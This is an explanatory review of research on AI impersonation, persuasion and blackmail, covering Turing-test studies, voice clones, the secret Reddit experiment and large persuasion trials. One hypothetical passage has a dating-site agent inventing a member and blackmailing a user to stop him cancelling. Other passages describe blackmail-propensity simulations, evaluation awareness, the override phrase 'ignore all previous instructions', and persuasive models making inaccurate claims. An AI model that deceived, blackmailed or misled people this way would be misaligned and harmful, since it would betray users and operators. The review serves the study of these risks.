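# Impersonation, persuasion and blackmail by AI models: what the evidence shows

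## What counts as impersonation, persuasion and blackmail, and what doing them at scale requires

Impersonation, persuasion and blackmail are ways of getting people to believe or do something, and all three rely largely on words. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text cheaply and in large quantities. Researchers, governments and AI companies have therefore asked whether a model, or a person using one, could deceive or pressure far more people than a human con artist could. The answer differs for each act and depends a good deal on parts of the work that have little to do with writing.

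### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from text how to generate written replies. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, describe how such models learn to predict patterns in the way people use language, often from hundreds of billions of words or more. That much text includes advertisements, sermons and begging letters. Developers later train the model to give replies that human raters prefer. Jones and Bergen find it plausible that this combination makes models persuasive, since they have learned how people talk and have also been tuned to draw particular reactions from readers.

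A prompt is the text a user types. Before it, the model usually reads a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever operates the product. A shop's system prompt might tell the model to be polite and discuss only orders, while a fraudster's might tell the same model that it is a nurse called Elena. Many companies add a safety classifier, a separate filter that blocks harmful requests or outputs. Such filters protect only the copies that a company runs itself. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, malicious users can get round them (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

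An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email or a browser, to take many steps towards a goal "with little to no human oversight", as Bengio and colleagues put it. The model still only writes text, but the software around it treats some of that text as commands, carries them out and returns the results to the model as more text, and the cycle repeats. What an agent can do therefore depends on which tools it has been given as well as on how well the model writes.

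### The acts

Suppose Ruth and her brother Paul have inherited a house, and Ruth wants Paul to agree to sell it. If she shows him the repair bills and lets him think it over, she is persuading him. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Ruth's persuasion is rational because the bills are real and Paul can weigh them. If she instead tells him every evening that a good son would not let their mother's house fall into ruin, until he signs to escape the guilt, she is manipulating him, because she gets her way by bypassing or weakening his capacity to reason. If she reports dry rot that no surveyor found, she is deceiving him by deliberately causing a false belief. If she writes to him in the surveyor's name, she is impersonating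 the surveyor.

Impersonation by a language model means passing for a human being, or for a particular person, to an audience that does not know otherwise. A chatbot that plays Napoleon at a pupil's request is not impersonating him, because the pupil knows it is a chatbot.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. For example, Ruth coerces her tenant Paul if she threatens to evict him unless he signs a document. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), held that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves them unchanged and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

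Blackmail is a kind of coercion in which someone backs a demand with a threat to disclose something damaging. Ruth blackmails Paul if she threatens to tell his wife about his gambling debts unless he signs the papers for the house. If she makes no demand and just tells his wife or posts the story publicly, she has not blackmailed him, because he can't prevent the disclosure by doing what she wants. Once the story is out, she also can't use the threat of revealing it to control him. The disclosure may still be cruel, wreck his marriage and, in some places, be unlawful.

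Blackmail does not require the secret to be true or the demand to be for money. A fabricated photograph is enough if the target fears its release. English law defines blackmail more broadly, as any unwarranted demand "with menaces" made for gain or to cause loss, whereas American law generally ties it to information. So-called emotional blackmail, such as a friend's threat to sulk, involves no disclosure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the tactics of manipulation.

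The definition of manipulation is disputed, which affects what researchers count. Bengio and colleagues define it as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a problem with all definitions based on hidden influence, which is that people notice when they are being nagged or guilt-tripped. A chatbot that openly makes a user feel guilty for logging off could therefore count as manipulative under one definition and not under another, and two research teams could score the same transcript differently. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter that places manipulation among rational persuasion, deception and coercion, finds that no combination of the three accounts for it and raises the suspicion that no definition will. Anyone measuring manipulation has to choose a definition and state it, as Akbulut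 and colleagues do.

### The steps of a large operation

An operation against thousands of people requires much more than a single lie does, and investigators had mapped most of those requirements before chatbots became common. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) starts from the observation that "any online operation has to be able to get online" and divides such operations into ten phases, from acquiring assets to surviving a takedown. The scheme is based on the abuses that threat intelligence teams at Meta, the owner of Facebook, regularly tackle, and it covers scams, espionage and influence campaigns. Not every operation goes through every phase, but breaking a phase that is present can disrupt at least part of the operation.

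For impersonation, persuasion and blackmail, a coarser division into six steps is enough. An invented fraud can illustrate them. A fraudster opens a dating-site profile as Elena, using the name and photographs of a real nurse in another country. He writes to several hundred people, including Martin, a widowed teacher. Over some weeks Martin grows fond of Elena, confides in her, and lends her money for a family emergency. When he stops lending, Elena threatens to send his letters to his daughters unless he pays.

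| Step | In the Elena fraud | What consists of writing | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find targets | The fraudster picks out lonely people with savings | Sorting and summarising profiles | Access to the site, or data about its members |
| Establish an identity | Elena acquires a past and a face | Her biography and posts | Accounts, a phone number, photographs, perhaps a voice |
| Hold the conversation | Weeks of letters | Nearly all of it | A channel that stays open, and a record of earlier letters |
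| Gain leverage | Martin comes to trust Elena and tells her secrets | The letters that win his trust, and later the threat | The private material, and a way to reach his daughters |
| Collect the benefit | Martin transfers money | The request | Bank accounts or digital wallets, and a way to move the money on |
| Avoid being stopped | The site closes Elena's profile and the fraudster returns | Rewording messages that filters catch | New accounts and connections |

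The same steps apply to a political campaign, with small changes. The leverage is trust or group loyalty, the benefit is a vote or a changed opinion, and nobody has to pay anything.

The conversation is the only part of the operation that consists almost entirely of writing. The other parts depend on what Nimmo and Hutchins call assets, which include SIM cards, bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and even office buildings. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran the best-known troll farm, bought credit card and bank account numbers from online sellers. Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people also costs money, often more than generating it.

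The scarcest of these resources limits the size of the operation. Suppose the fraudster has software that can hold ten thousand conversations at once but has only forty bank accounts, and the banks close each account after three suspicious payments. He can collect at most 120 payments. Better letters might increase the amount each victim sends, but not the number of payments he can collect.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on agents that recruit people into crime, argues that an agent with credit card details and access to a labour-hire platform can pay people to do what it cannot do itself. People have run similar operations without an AI agent. In 2020 the Internet Research Agency set up a false news site called PeaceData, advertised for freelance writers, and paid them through PayPal without their knowing who employed them. Hiring people can therefore make up for missing access,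 but somebody still has to provide the card, the account and the money, and each person hired may reveal the operation.

A mass mailing reaches a million people with one text that fits none of them well, while a skilled con artist writes to each victim individually but can manage only a few at a time. A language model could change this trade-off by writing individually to a great many people. Bengio and colleagues call any harm this adds marginal risk, meaning the increase over what existing technologies already make possible. The Elena fraud should therefore be compared with what a fraudster could do with hired typists and a folder of stock letters.

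### Who chooses the harm

The Elena fraud can run with very different amounts of human involvement.

The simplest arrangement is drafting, in which the fraudster copies Martin's latest letter into a chatbot, asks for a reply, corrects it and sends it himself. His working hours still limit how many people he can keep up with. Under delegation, he writes a system prompt with Elena's biography and the aim of obtaining money, connects the model to the site's messages, and lets the software answer four hundred people day and night. He may still keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews and approves certain actions before the software carries them out. For example, he might decide himself whom to threaten. Both drafting and delegation are human-directed use, because a person chose the harmful aim.

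In unprompted action, no person is trying to commit fraud. Suppose an honest dating company gives an agent access to members' messages and asks it to reduce cancellations. Its instructions don't mention deceit. The agent writes to a member named Martin, posing as Elena, a member who doesn't exist. When he tries to cancel anyway, it threatens to show his letters to his daughters unless he renews. The agent has chosen deception and blackmail as means to another end. "Chosen" here means only that the agent did these things when it could have done others, and doesn't imply feelings or malice.

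Martin may be unable to tell the arrangements apart, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to prevent them. Bengio and colleagues classify deliberate harm as malicious use and a system's failure to operate as intended as a malfunction, and the two need different remedies. A chatbot company can refuse the fraudster's requests or close his account. The dating company has no fraudster to ban, so it has to look at the model's training, the tools it connected to the model, and which actions a person must approve. Some cases are hard to classify. If the company's system prompt had told the agent to keep members whatever it takes, it would be debatable whether the company or the agent chose the threat.

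### Capability, propensity and efficacy

Claims that a model "can blackmail people" often conflate three quantities: capability, propensity and efficacy. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. Efficacy is how much the people targeted change what they believe or do.

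In the case of the threat to Martin, a model has the capability if it can write a believable threat when someone tries to make it do so. Its propensity is how often it makes such a threat under stated conditions, for instance in a hundred runs of the dating company's task. The threat's efficacy is how many people in Martin's position pay.

A model's capability, its propensity and its effect on people do not determine one another. A model that refuses every plain request for a threat may still be able to write one if the request is reworded or the model is run without filters, so a failed attempt to elicit a behaviour is weak evidence that the capability is absent. Propensity depends on the conditions, and a new system prompt can change it substantially. A model may also threaten often and be ignored. Akbulut and colleagues make this point about manipulation, arguing that it succeeds only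 if a person changes course, so a test that scores only the model's text cannot establish success.

### Kinds of evidence

Experiments with human participants are the best source of evidence on how well these tactics work. They can show whether people notice that they are talking to a machine, and how much a conversation changes their opinions or what they do with their money, compared with a control group. The stakes stay low because researchers cannot ethically do participants serious harm. Bengio and colleagues add that being wrong, or changing one's mind, has more serious consequences outside the laboratory.

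To learn how often an agent would resort to blackmail, researchers run it many times through a scenario set in a fictional company with fictional employees. These simulations measure the agent's propensity to blackmail under the conditions the researchers wrote, which they can vary one at a time. The simulations cannot show whether a real employee would give in. Another limitation is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

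Studies of products on the market show how chatbots affect people who use them for their own reasons. Cause and effect are harder to separate in these studies. If users are lonely, for example, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have sought it out because they already were.

Criminal cases and the misuse reports that AI companies and platforms publish show that someone has committed a particular kind of misuse, and often which steps they automated. They are poor guides to how common that misuse is, because victims of fraud and extortion keep quiet out of embarrassment, as Bengio and colleagues note, and each investigating team sees only some parts of an operation, as Nimmo and Hutchins stress. For influence campaigns, these reports can also indicate how many real people an operation reached, which can't be inferred from how much it posted.

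One well-documented incident is enough to show that an autonomous agent can take unprompted action of this kind outside the laboratory. Incident reports can't show how often this happens, because they don't include the number of agents that had the opportunity and didn't act.

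## Experiments on whether people can tell a model from a human

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing wanted a practical substitute for the question of whether machines can think. Researchers studying impersonation can use the game more narrowly, to measure how often a program convinces someone that it is a person.

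### The three-party test

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the test with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays participants in research. In each round, an interrogator uses a split screen to chat with two "witnesses", another participant and a program, knowing that exactly one is a machine. Both witnesses try to convince the interrogator that they are human. The interrogator writes first in each chat, and the two sides then take turns sending one message. After five minutes, the interrogator decides which witness is human, rates their own confidence and gives a reason. The software delays the program's replies based on the length of the messages, because instant answers would reveal that it is a machine.

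Everyone played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness, which yielded 1,023 usable games. The median conversation was eight messages long. The programs included OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o; LLaMa-3.1-405B, a Meta model that anyone can download; and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s used to check whether interrogators could spot an easy case.

The table gives each program's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human. The last column comes from a later experiment with longer games.

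| Program | Told to play a character? | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Interrogators who can't tell a program from a person have to guess, so they will judge the program to be the human about 50% of the time. A program that everybody sees through will score close to zero. GPT-4.5, when given a character to play, was judged to be the human in 185 of its 254 games across both groups, or 73%. That is too often for guesswork, so interrogators must have noticed some difference between the model and the real person and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The model seems to have matched their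 idea of how a human chats better than the actual humans did.

Claims that a model is merely as convincing as a person need more caution. LLaMa's 45% rate with the undergraduates doesn't differ significantly from chance, but it comes from 108 games, so a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 55% would fit the result.

Earlier studies often used a two-party version, in which the judge chats with a single partner and says whether it is human. Jones and Bergen cite one in which people judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time. Such figures are harder to interpret than those from the three-party game, where one witness is always a machine, because a trusting judge in the two-party version may call every partner human.

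### What the character adds

With or without a persona, the prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included recent news and the instructions that human players received. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This addition raised the share of games in which interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human from 36% to 73%.

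Jones and Bergen arrived at this prompt by trying five prompts on seven models and keeping what worked best, so the 73% measures capability. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. This is a small obstacle for a fraudster, who has to write a character such as Elena only once. It might be a larger one for an agent that began impersonating people unprompted and had to invent the character itself.

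The interrogators' questions help to explain why a slangy student did so well. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly cited style and the flow of the chat as reasons for their verdicts. Some took ignorance as a sign of a human because they assumed an AI would have known the answer. Asking about human experiences was among the least successful tactics, perhaps because the models learned from a vast amount of writing about subjects such as love and the weather.

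Interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few did this, and those few may just have been better at the task. Knowledge of language models, age and frequent chatbot use made no consistent difference.

The undergraduates did somewhat better than the Prolific workers. They were at the same university as the human witnesses and could ask about things on campus, which may explain the gap.

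### Longer games and automated judges

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games that each had to last the full fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%. GPT-5's figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4.5's 76%, since both the model and the length of the game had changed. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate was nine points lower in the long games than in the short ones, and ELIZA's was ten points lower. The extra time probably helped, but people still couldn't reliably pick out LLaMa. A fifteen-minute game can't show whether a model would stay consistent over the weeks that a romance fraud lasts.

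The transcripts contain clues that the interrogators missed. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave programs 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games and asked which conversation in each pair was between two humans. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in the wording, was right 89% of the time. The best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78% of the time, and the original interrogators 55%. Persona prompts made both people and language models less accurate. Human accuracy was 69% against models without a persona and 40% against models with one, and Opus dropped from 96% to 59%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed.

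A dating site that scanned its messages might therefore catch bots that its members can't. But judging a single conversation is harder than picking which of two involves a machine, and GPTZero was 77% accurate on single conversations. If it errs equally often on people and on bots, and one member in twenty is a bot, it would flag five or six real people for every bot it caught. Language models released since those games may also write differently from the ones on which Hager and colleagues tested GPTZero.

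### When nobody is looking for a machine

Unlike Turing-test players, people reading an internet forum usually aren't on their guard. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on users of r/changemyview without telling them. This section of the discussion site Reddit has 3.8 million users, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Posters can award a "delta" to a commenter who shifts their view.

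The Decoder reports that the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every thirteen comments. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* describes bots that used invented identities, including some that claimed to be rape survivors, to work with trauma patients, or to be Black people opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. A separate model read the posting history of the person being replied to and guessed their age, race, gender, location and politics, so that the comment could exploit these traits.

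Reddit said it had not known of the experiment until afterwards, and the forum's moderators learned of it from the researchers. Dozens of accounts had operated for four months on a closely moderated forum without the moderators or the company stopping the experiment, though individual readers may have had suspicions. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers read the comments before posting them. They could therefore have held back any that sounded wrong, which makes the case better evidence about a model with human supervisors than about one running unattended.

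Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* describes a first draft of the results, which put the AI comments at three to six times as persuasive as human ones. Deltas are a rough measure of persuasion because they record that a poster gave someone credit on the day, but not whether the change of mind lasted. The figure may also reflect lies about who was speaking, and not only the quality of the model's arguments. An argument about sexual violence carries more weight when it seems to come from a survivor, and an honest commenter without that experience can't claim to be one.

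The moderators objected that nobody had consented. They called the experiment "psychological manipulation" (Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*) and rejected the excuse that no one had done such a study before. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025) and announced legal demands against the researchers. The researchers said they had reviewed each comment to keep out harmful or unethical content. They had also told the moderators about the experiment themselves, a step they had planned as part of the study. The university stood by its approval but warned the principal investigator (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

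People read differently when they know bots are present, which is a real methodological problem behind the dispute. But that doesn't justify researchers experimenting on any unsuspecting person, least of all someone discussing rape with an invented victim.

### Imitating one person's writing

The experiments described so far test whether a model can pass for a human, with no specific person to imitate. Posing as Martin's daughter would be a different task, because Martin knows how she writes and what they did together last summer.

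Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, adapted the three-party game to friends. They began with ten groups of three close friends. In each round, one friend chatted anonymously with the other two and had up to ten minutes to work out which was a named friend and which was impersonating that friend. They got it right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is statistically no better than chance, and those who got it wrong were still 72% confident on average. The task was harder because players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and forfeited the prize if they asked unrelated personal questions.

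The researchers then built an imitation of the lead author. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that is now obsolete, a 2,400-word autobiography, his scores on a personality test and a description of his writing habits. Before each reply, the system also fetched 50 relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages from ten years of his conversations. The researchers did not retrain the model, and each call to it cost about four cents.

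Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues took part without knowing that a model was playing. When the model competed with a friend doing an impression of the author, interrogators picked the model in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author himself, who had to handle two chats at once, they picked the author in 13 of 20. Both results are compatible with guessing, so the samples are too small to establish that the model is more convincing than a friend's impression or less convincing than the author himself.

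The friends' comments afterwards are more informative. Several thought the imitation overdid his habits, using too many emojis and the same greeting three times. One had called him incompetent and found it odd that he didn't push back. Another recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The model had access to the same exchange but didn't use it, although shared memories are what a stranger would lack. Still, when asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. Like the Zurich team, Wellyanto and colleagues didn't tell participants that a model was involved, but their participants had signed up for a study and learned the truth when it ended.

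Retraining a model on a person's own messages may make it better at impersonating them. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) did this with small downloadable models and added a memory of personal facts. Judges who knew the person mistook these models for a human in 44% of conversations, compared with 25% for the best version that used only a prompt. These were two-party conversations, so the 44% can't be compared with the win rates in the friends' game. But the result means that a fraudster with a stolen message archive would not need a leading company's model.

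People who know the person being imitated seem much harder to fool than strangers, so Martin's bank would be easier to fool than Martin. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), judges chose among candidate replies, one of which the person had really written. The five strangers picked some of the imitations at least as often as the real reply, whereas the seven acquaintances picked the real reply most often. Twelve judges is a very small sample, but the result fits the New Orleans remark and the undergraduates' small advantage in the Turing test.

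### Cloned voices

People recognise their relatives on the telephone largely by voice. Software can clone a person's voice from recordings, and a cloned voice could provide some of the proof of identity that text lacks. Fraudsters have already used cloned voices.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers and played recordings to listeners. The listeners took the clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and they correctly identified artificial voices only about 60% of the time, not far above chance. Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also found that listeners tended to call clones human, although overall they did not rate the clones as more human than real recordings. The clones in this study came from cheap,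 simple tools that needed little recorded speech. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not improve their judgements.

In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a spoken version of the Turing test, people judged 73% of dialogues correctly. The best of nine AI models given the same task judged only 63% correctly, so the automated judges' advantage in text didn't carry over to speech. The designs differ too much for a direct comparison with the clone studies, but the results suggest that people detect a machine more easily in a spoken conversation than in a recording.

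The listeners in the clone studies heard short recordings of people they presumably didn't know. A daughter might notice something wrong in her father's voice that a stranger would miss, or she might be too afraid for him to listen closely. She could also hang up and call him on the number she already has. The Turing-test players had no separate way to check, and the friends in Wellyanto's game forfeited their prize if they asked the obvious personal question. Outside the laboratory, a target usually has some way to check, but has to become suspicious enough to use it.

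## Experiments on how far conversation with a model changes minds and behaviour

Researchers use randomised experiments to test whether a model changes what people think or do, which is a separate question from whether it can pass for human. The first such experiments on language models used short written messages. According to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review of that early work, messages by OpenAI's GPT-3 raised American voters' support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2–4% on average. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the later GPT-4 against professional political consultants on 4,955 Americans. On vaccine mandates, deportations and claims of election rigging, the model's plain messages moved opinion two to three points further than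 the consultants' did on a 100-point scale.

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues later reported that models can also talk people into such theories.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

In the standard experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them either to a conversation in which a model argues for the statement or to a control group that hears no argument. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Because assignment is random, the difference between the groups' final average ratings is an estimate of the conversation's effect.

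Suppose 2,000 people, split into a persuasion group and a control group, rate the statement "Britain should build more nuclear power stations", and both groups average 50 at the start. After the conversations, the persuasion group averages 61 and the control group 52. The effect is 61 − 52 = 9 percentage points. The persuasion group's rise of 11 points overstates the effect, because the control group rose by 2 without hearing any argument.

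A 9-point effect on opinion is an average, not the share of people who switched sides. Everyone may have moved by 9 points, or one person in five may have moved by 45 while the rest didn't move. The effect is a difference in the share of people only when the outcome is an act, such as signing a petition. If 30% of the control group sign and 50% of the persuasion group do, the effect is 20 points, but it would be a mistake to call that twice as large as a 10-point shift in opinion, because the two effects measure different things.

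Most of the studies below are preregistered, which means the researchers recorded their plan before collecting data. This makes it harder for them to try many analyses and publish only the most striking one.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of such experiments. Tens of thousands of British adults recruited through Prolific held more than 91,000 conversations with 19 models. In each conversation, the model argued for one of 707 political positions. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. Participants could collect their fee after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

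The average effect was 9.4 points. The table shows how much various changes added, along with the starting effects given in the version of Hackenburg and colleagues' paper that *Science* accepted.

| Change | Effect before the change | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 8.6 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o in conversation instead of one 200-word message | 6.1 | +2.9 |
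| Choosing the most promising reply at each turn (downloadable models) | 7.3 | +2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 8.3 | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | +1.6 |
| Choosing the most promising reply at each turn (companies' own models) | 9.8 | +0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | +0.4 |

The largest gain in persuasiveness came from post-training, the stage in which a developer adjusts the behaviour of a model that has already learned from text. In a direct comparison of two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. It also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both thought to be considerably larger. Larger models were more persuasive among downloadable models that all had the same post-training, but the researchers found no reliable link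 between size and persuasiveness among the companies' models.

The researchers also tried training for persuasion directly. A second model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the reader. At each turn the main model drafted at least twelve replies, and the software sent the one predicted to shift the reader most. This raised the persuasive effect of the smaller of two Llama models from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to copy successful conversations produced no measurable gain.

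A Llama of that size can run on a laptop, so a company's filters would not stop someone from using it this way. But the experiment also relied on a version of GPT-4o to rank the replies. The researchers had adapted that model through OpenAI's paid service, and it needed tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured. A political organisation with money could repeat this, but a lone fraudster probably couldn't.

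Prompting required far fewer resources. The researchers compared the bare instruction "Be as persuasive as you can" with prompts based on theories of persuasion. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence did best. Two methods with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the bare instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

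The models' claims were often inaccurate, especially in the conditions that persuaded best. An automated checker, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts. That version's share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower than that of its less persuasive predecessor. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining every advantage would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

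The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told the larger Llama to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. But this is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, and it doesn't rule out that a well-chosen lie persuades better than the truth.

### Whether it helps to know the person

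Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using personal data to tailor a model's arguments to each individual, which many people fear models will do, and none added more than one point to the persuasive effect. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that came with demographic and political details, and used the same details to choose between draft replies.

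Other work has given more cause for concern. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues of messages that GPT-4 tailored to personal data. The study found that models were more likely than human opponents to increase agreement in conversation, but they may have done so for reasons other than the personal data. To measure the data's effect, researchers have to compare the same model with and without it, as Hackenburg and colleagues did on a much larger scale.

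Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports on another study in which neither customised messages nor conversations did better than one basic argument. The result for conversations conflicts with the gains in the table above. Hackenburg and colleagues found an advantage for conversation with both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may depend on the subject and on what the model does with its extra turns.

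In the GPT-4 experiment with consultants, the researchers had the model pose as a Democrat or Republican by using that party's language without naming the party. On average, these messages persuaded fellow partisans no better than GPT-4's ordinary ones. Readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time, so the imitation may just have been poor. The bots in the Zurich experiment on Reddit claimed specific experiences, such as surviving rape, a kind of lie that the party experiment didn't test.

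Personalisation in these studies meant giving the model a few facts about someone's background and opinions. A model gets some of this from conversation anyway, because people say what they object to and it can reply. None of the researchers gave a model the confidences and affection that Elena had from Martin after several weeks.

### Voters and candidates

Policy questions are a fairly easy test of persuasion because many people have never thought hard about issues such as rail subsidies, but most voters already have an opinion of a presidential candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) therefore tested persuasion about candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

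The conversations changed candidate preferences in all three countries. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports that American preferences shifted by nearly four points after about six minutes, and that strong partisans moved as well. That shift is less than half the average effect on British policy questions. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but one would expect a smaller effect where opinions are firmer. Lin and colleagues note that the American shift is still larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements.

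As in Britain, evidence was the most persuasive. Nature Asia (2025) reports that arguments about policy persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's character, and that in every country the models supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Vargiu and Nai suggest that models may have more information about one side than the other, so an instruction to be honest won't make them equally accurate about both.

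The participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them, but it still succeeded. A model therefore doesn't have to pass for human to change someone's mind. Requiring chatbots to identify themselves would protect people from being deceived about whom they are talking to, but it might do little to reduce the effect of the arguments. The political scientist Lisa Argyle judged models to be effective but not extraordinary persuaders in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, her commentary on the British and three-country studies.

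### Contests with paid humans

A nine-point shift is hard to judge without knowing how large a shift a person could have achieved in the same chat. Comparing the model with volunteers can overstate its advantage, because people with nothing to gain may not try very hard, so Liu and colleagues paid both sides.

In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a partner, either one of 354 human persuaders or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the software assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker took their advice. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not help.

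Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1% of the time when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a human did. Claude's advantage was therefore about three times as large for deception as for the truth, though there was little room for improvement when almost everyone was already choosing the right answer. These percentages include people who would have picked the same answer unaided, but quiz takers given deceptive advice also got fewer answers right than those who worked alone.

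Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, while the humans' did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that quiz takers complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 indicated that the size of the AI's advantage over humans also depends on the model.

The paid persuaders in this quiz were ordinary members of the public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with more skilled persuaders. Its four preregistered experiments, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026, comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and in the three experiments on opinions they all had instructions to rely on information. The participants whom the models tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or a program.

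The first experiment tested the models against ordinary people, against the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and against debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practised for about an hour and a half on real participants and could win £1,000 bonuses. The models still moved opinion 6.0 points more than the debaters did.

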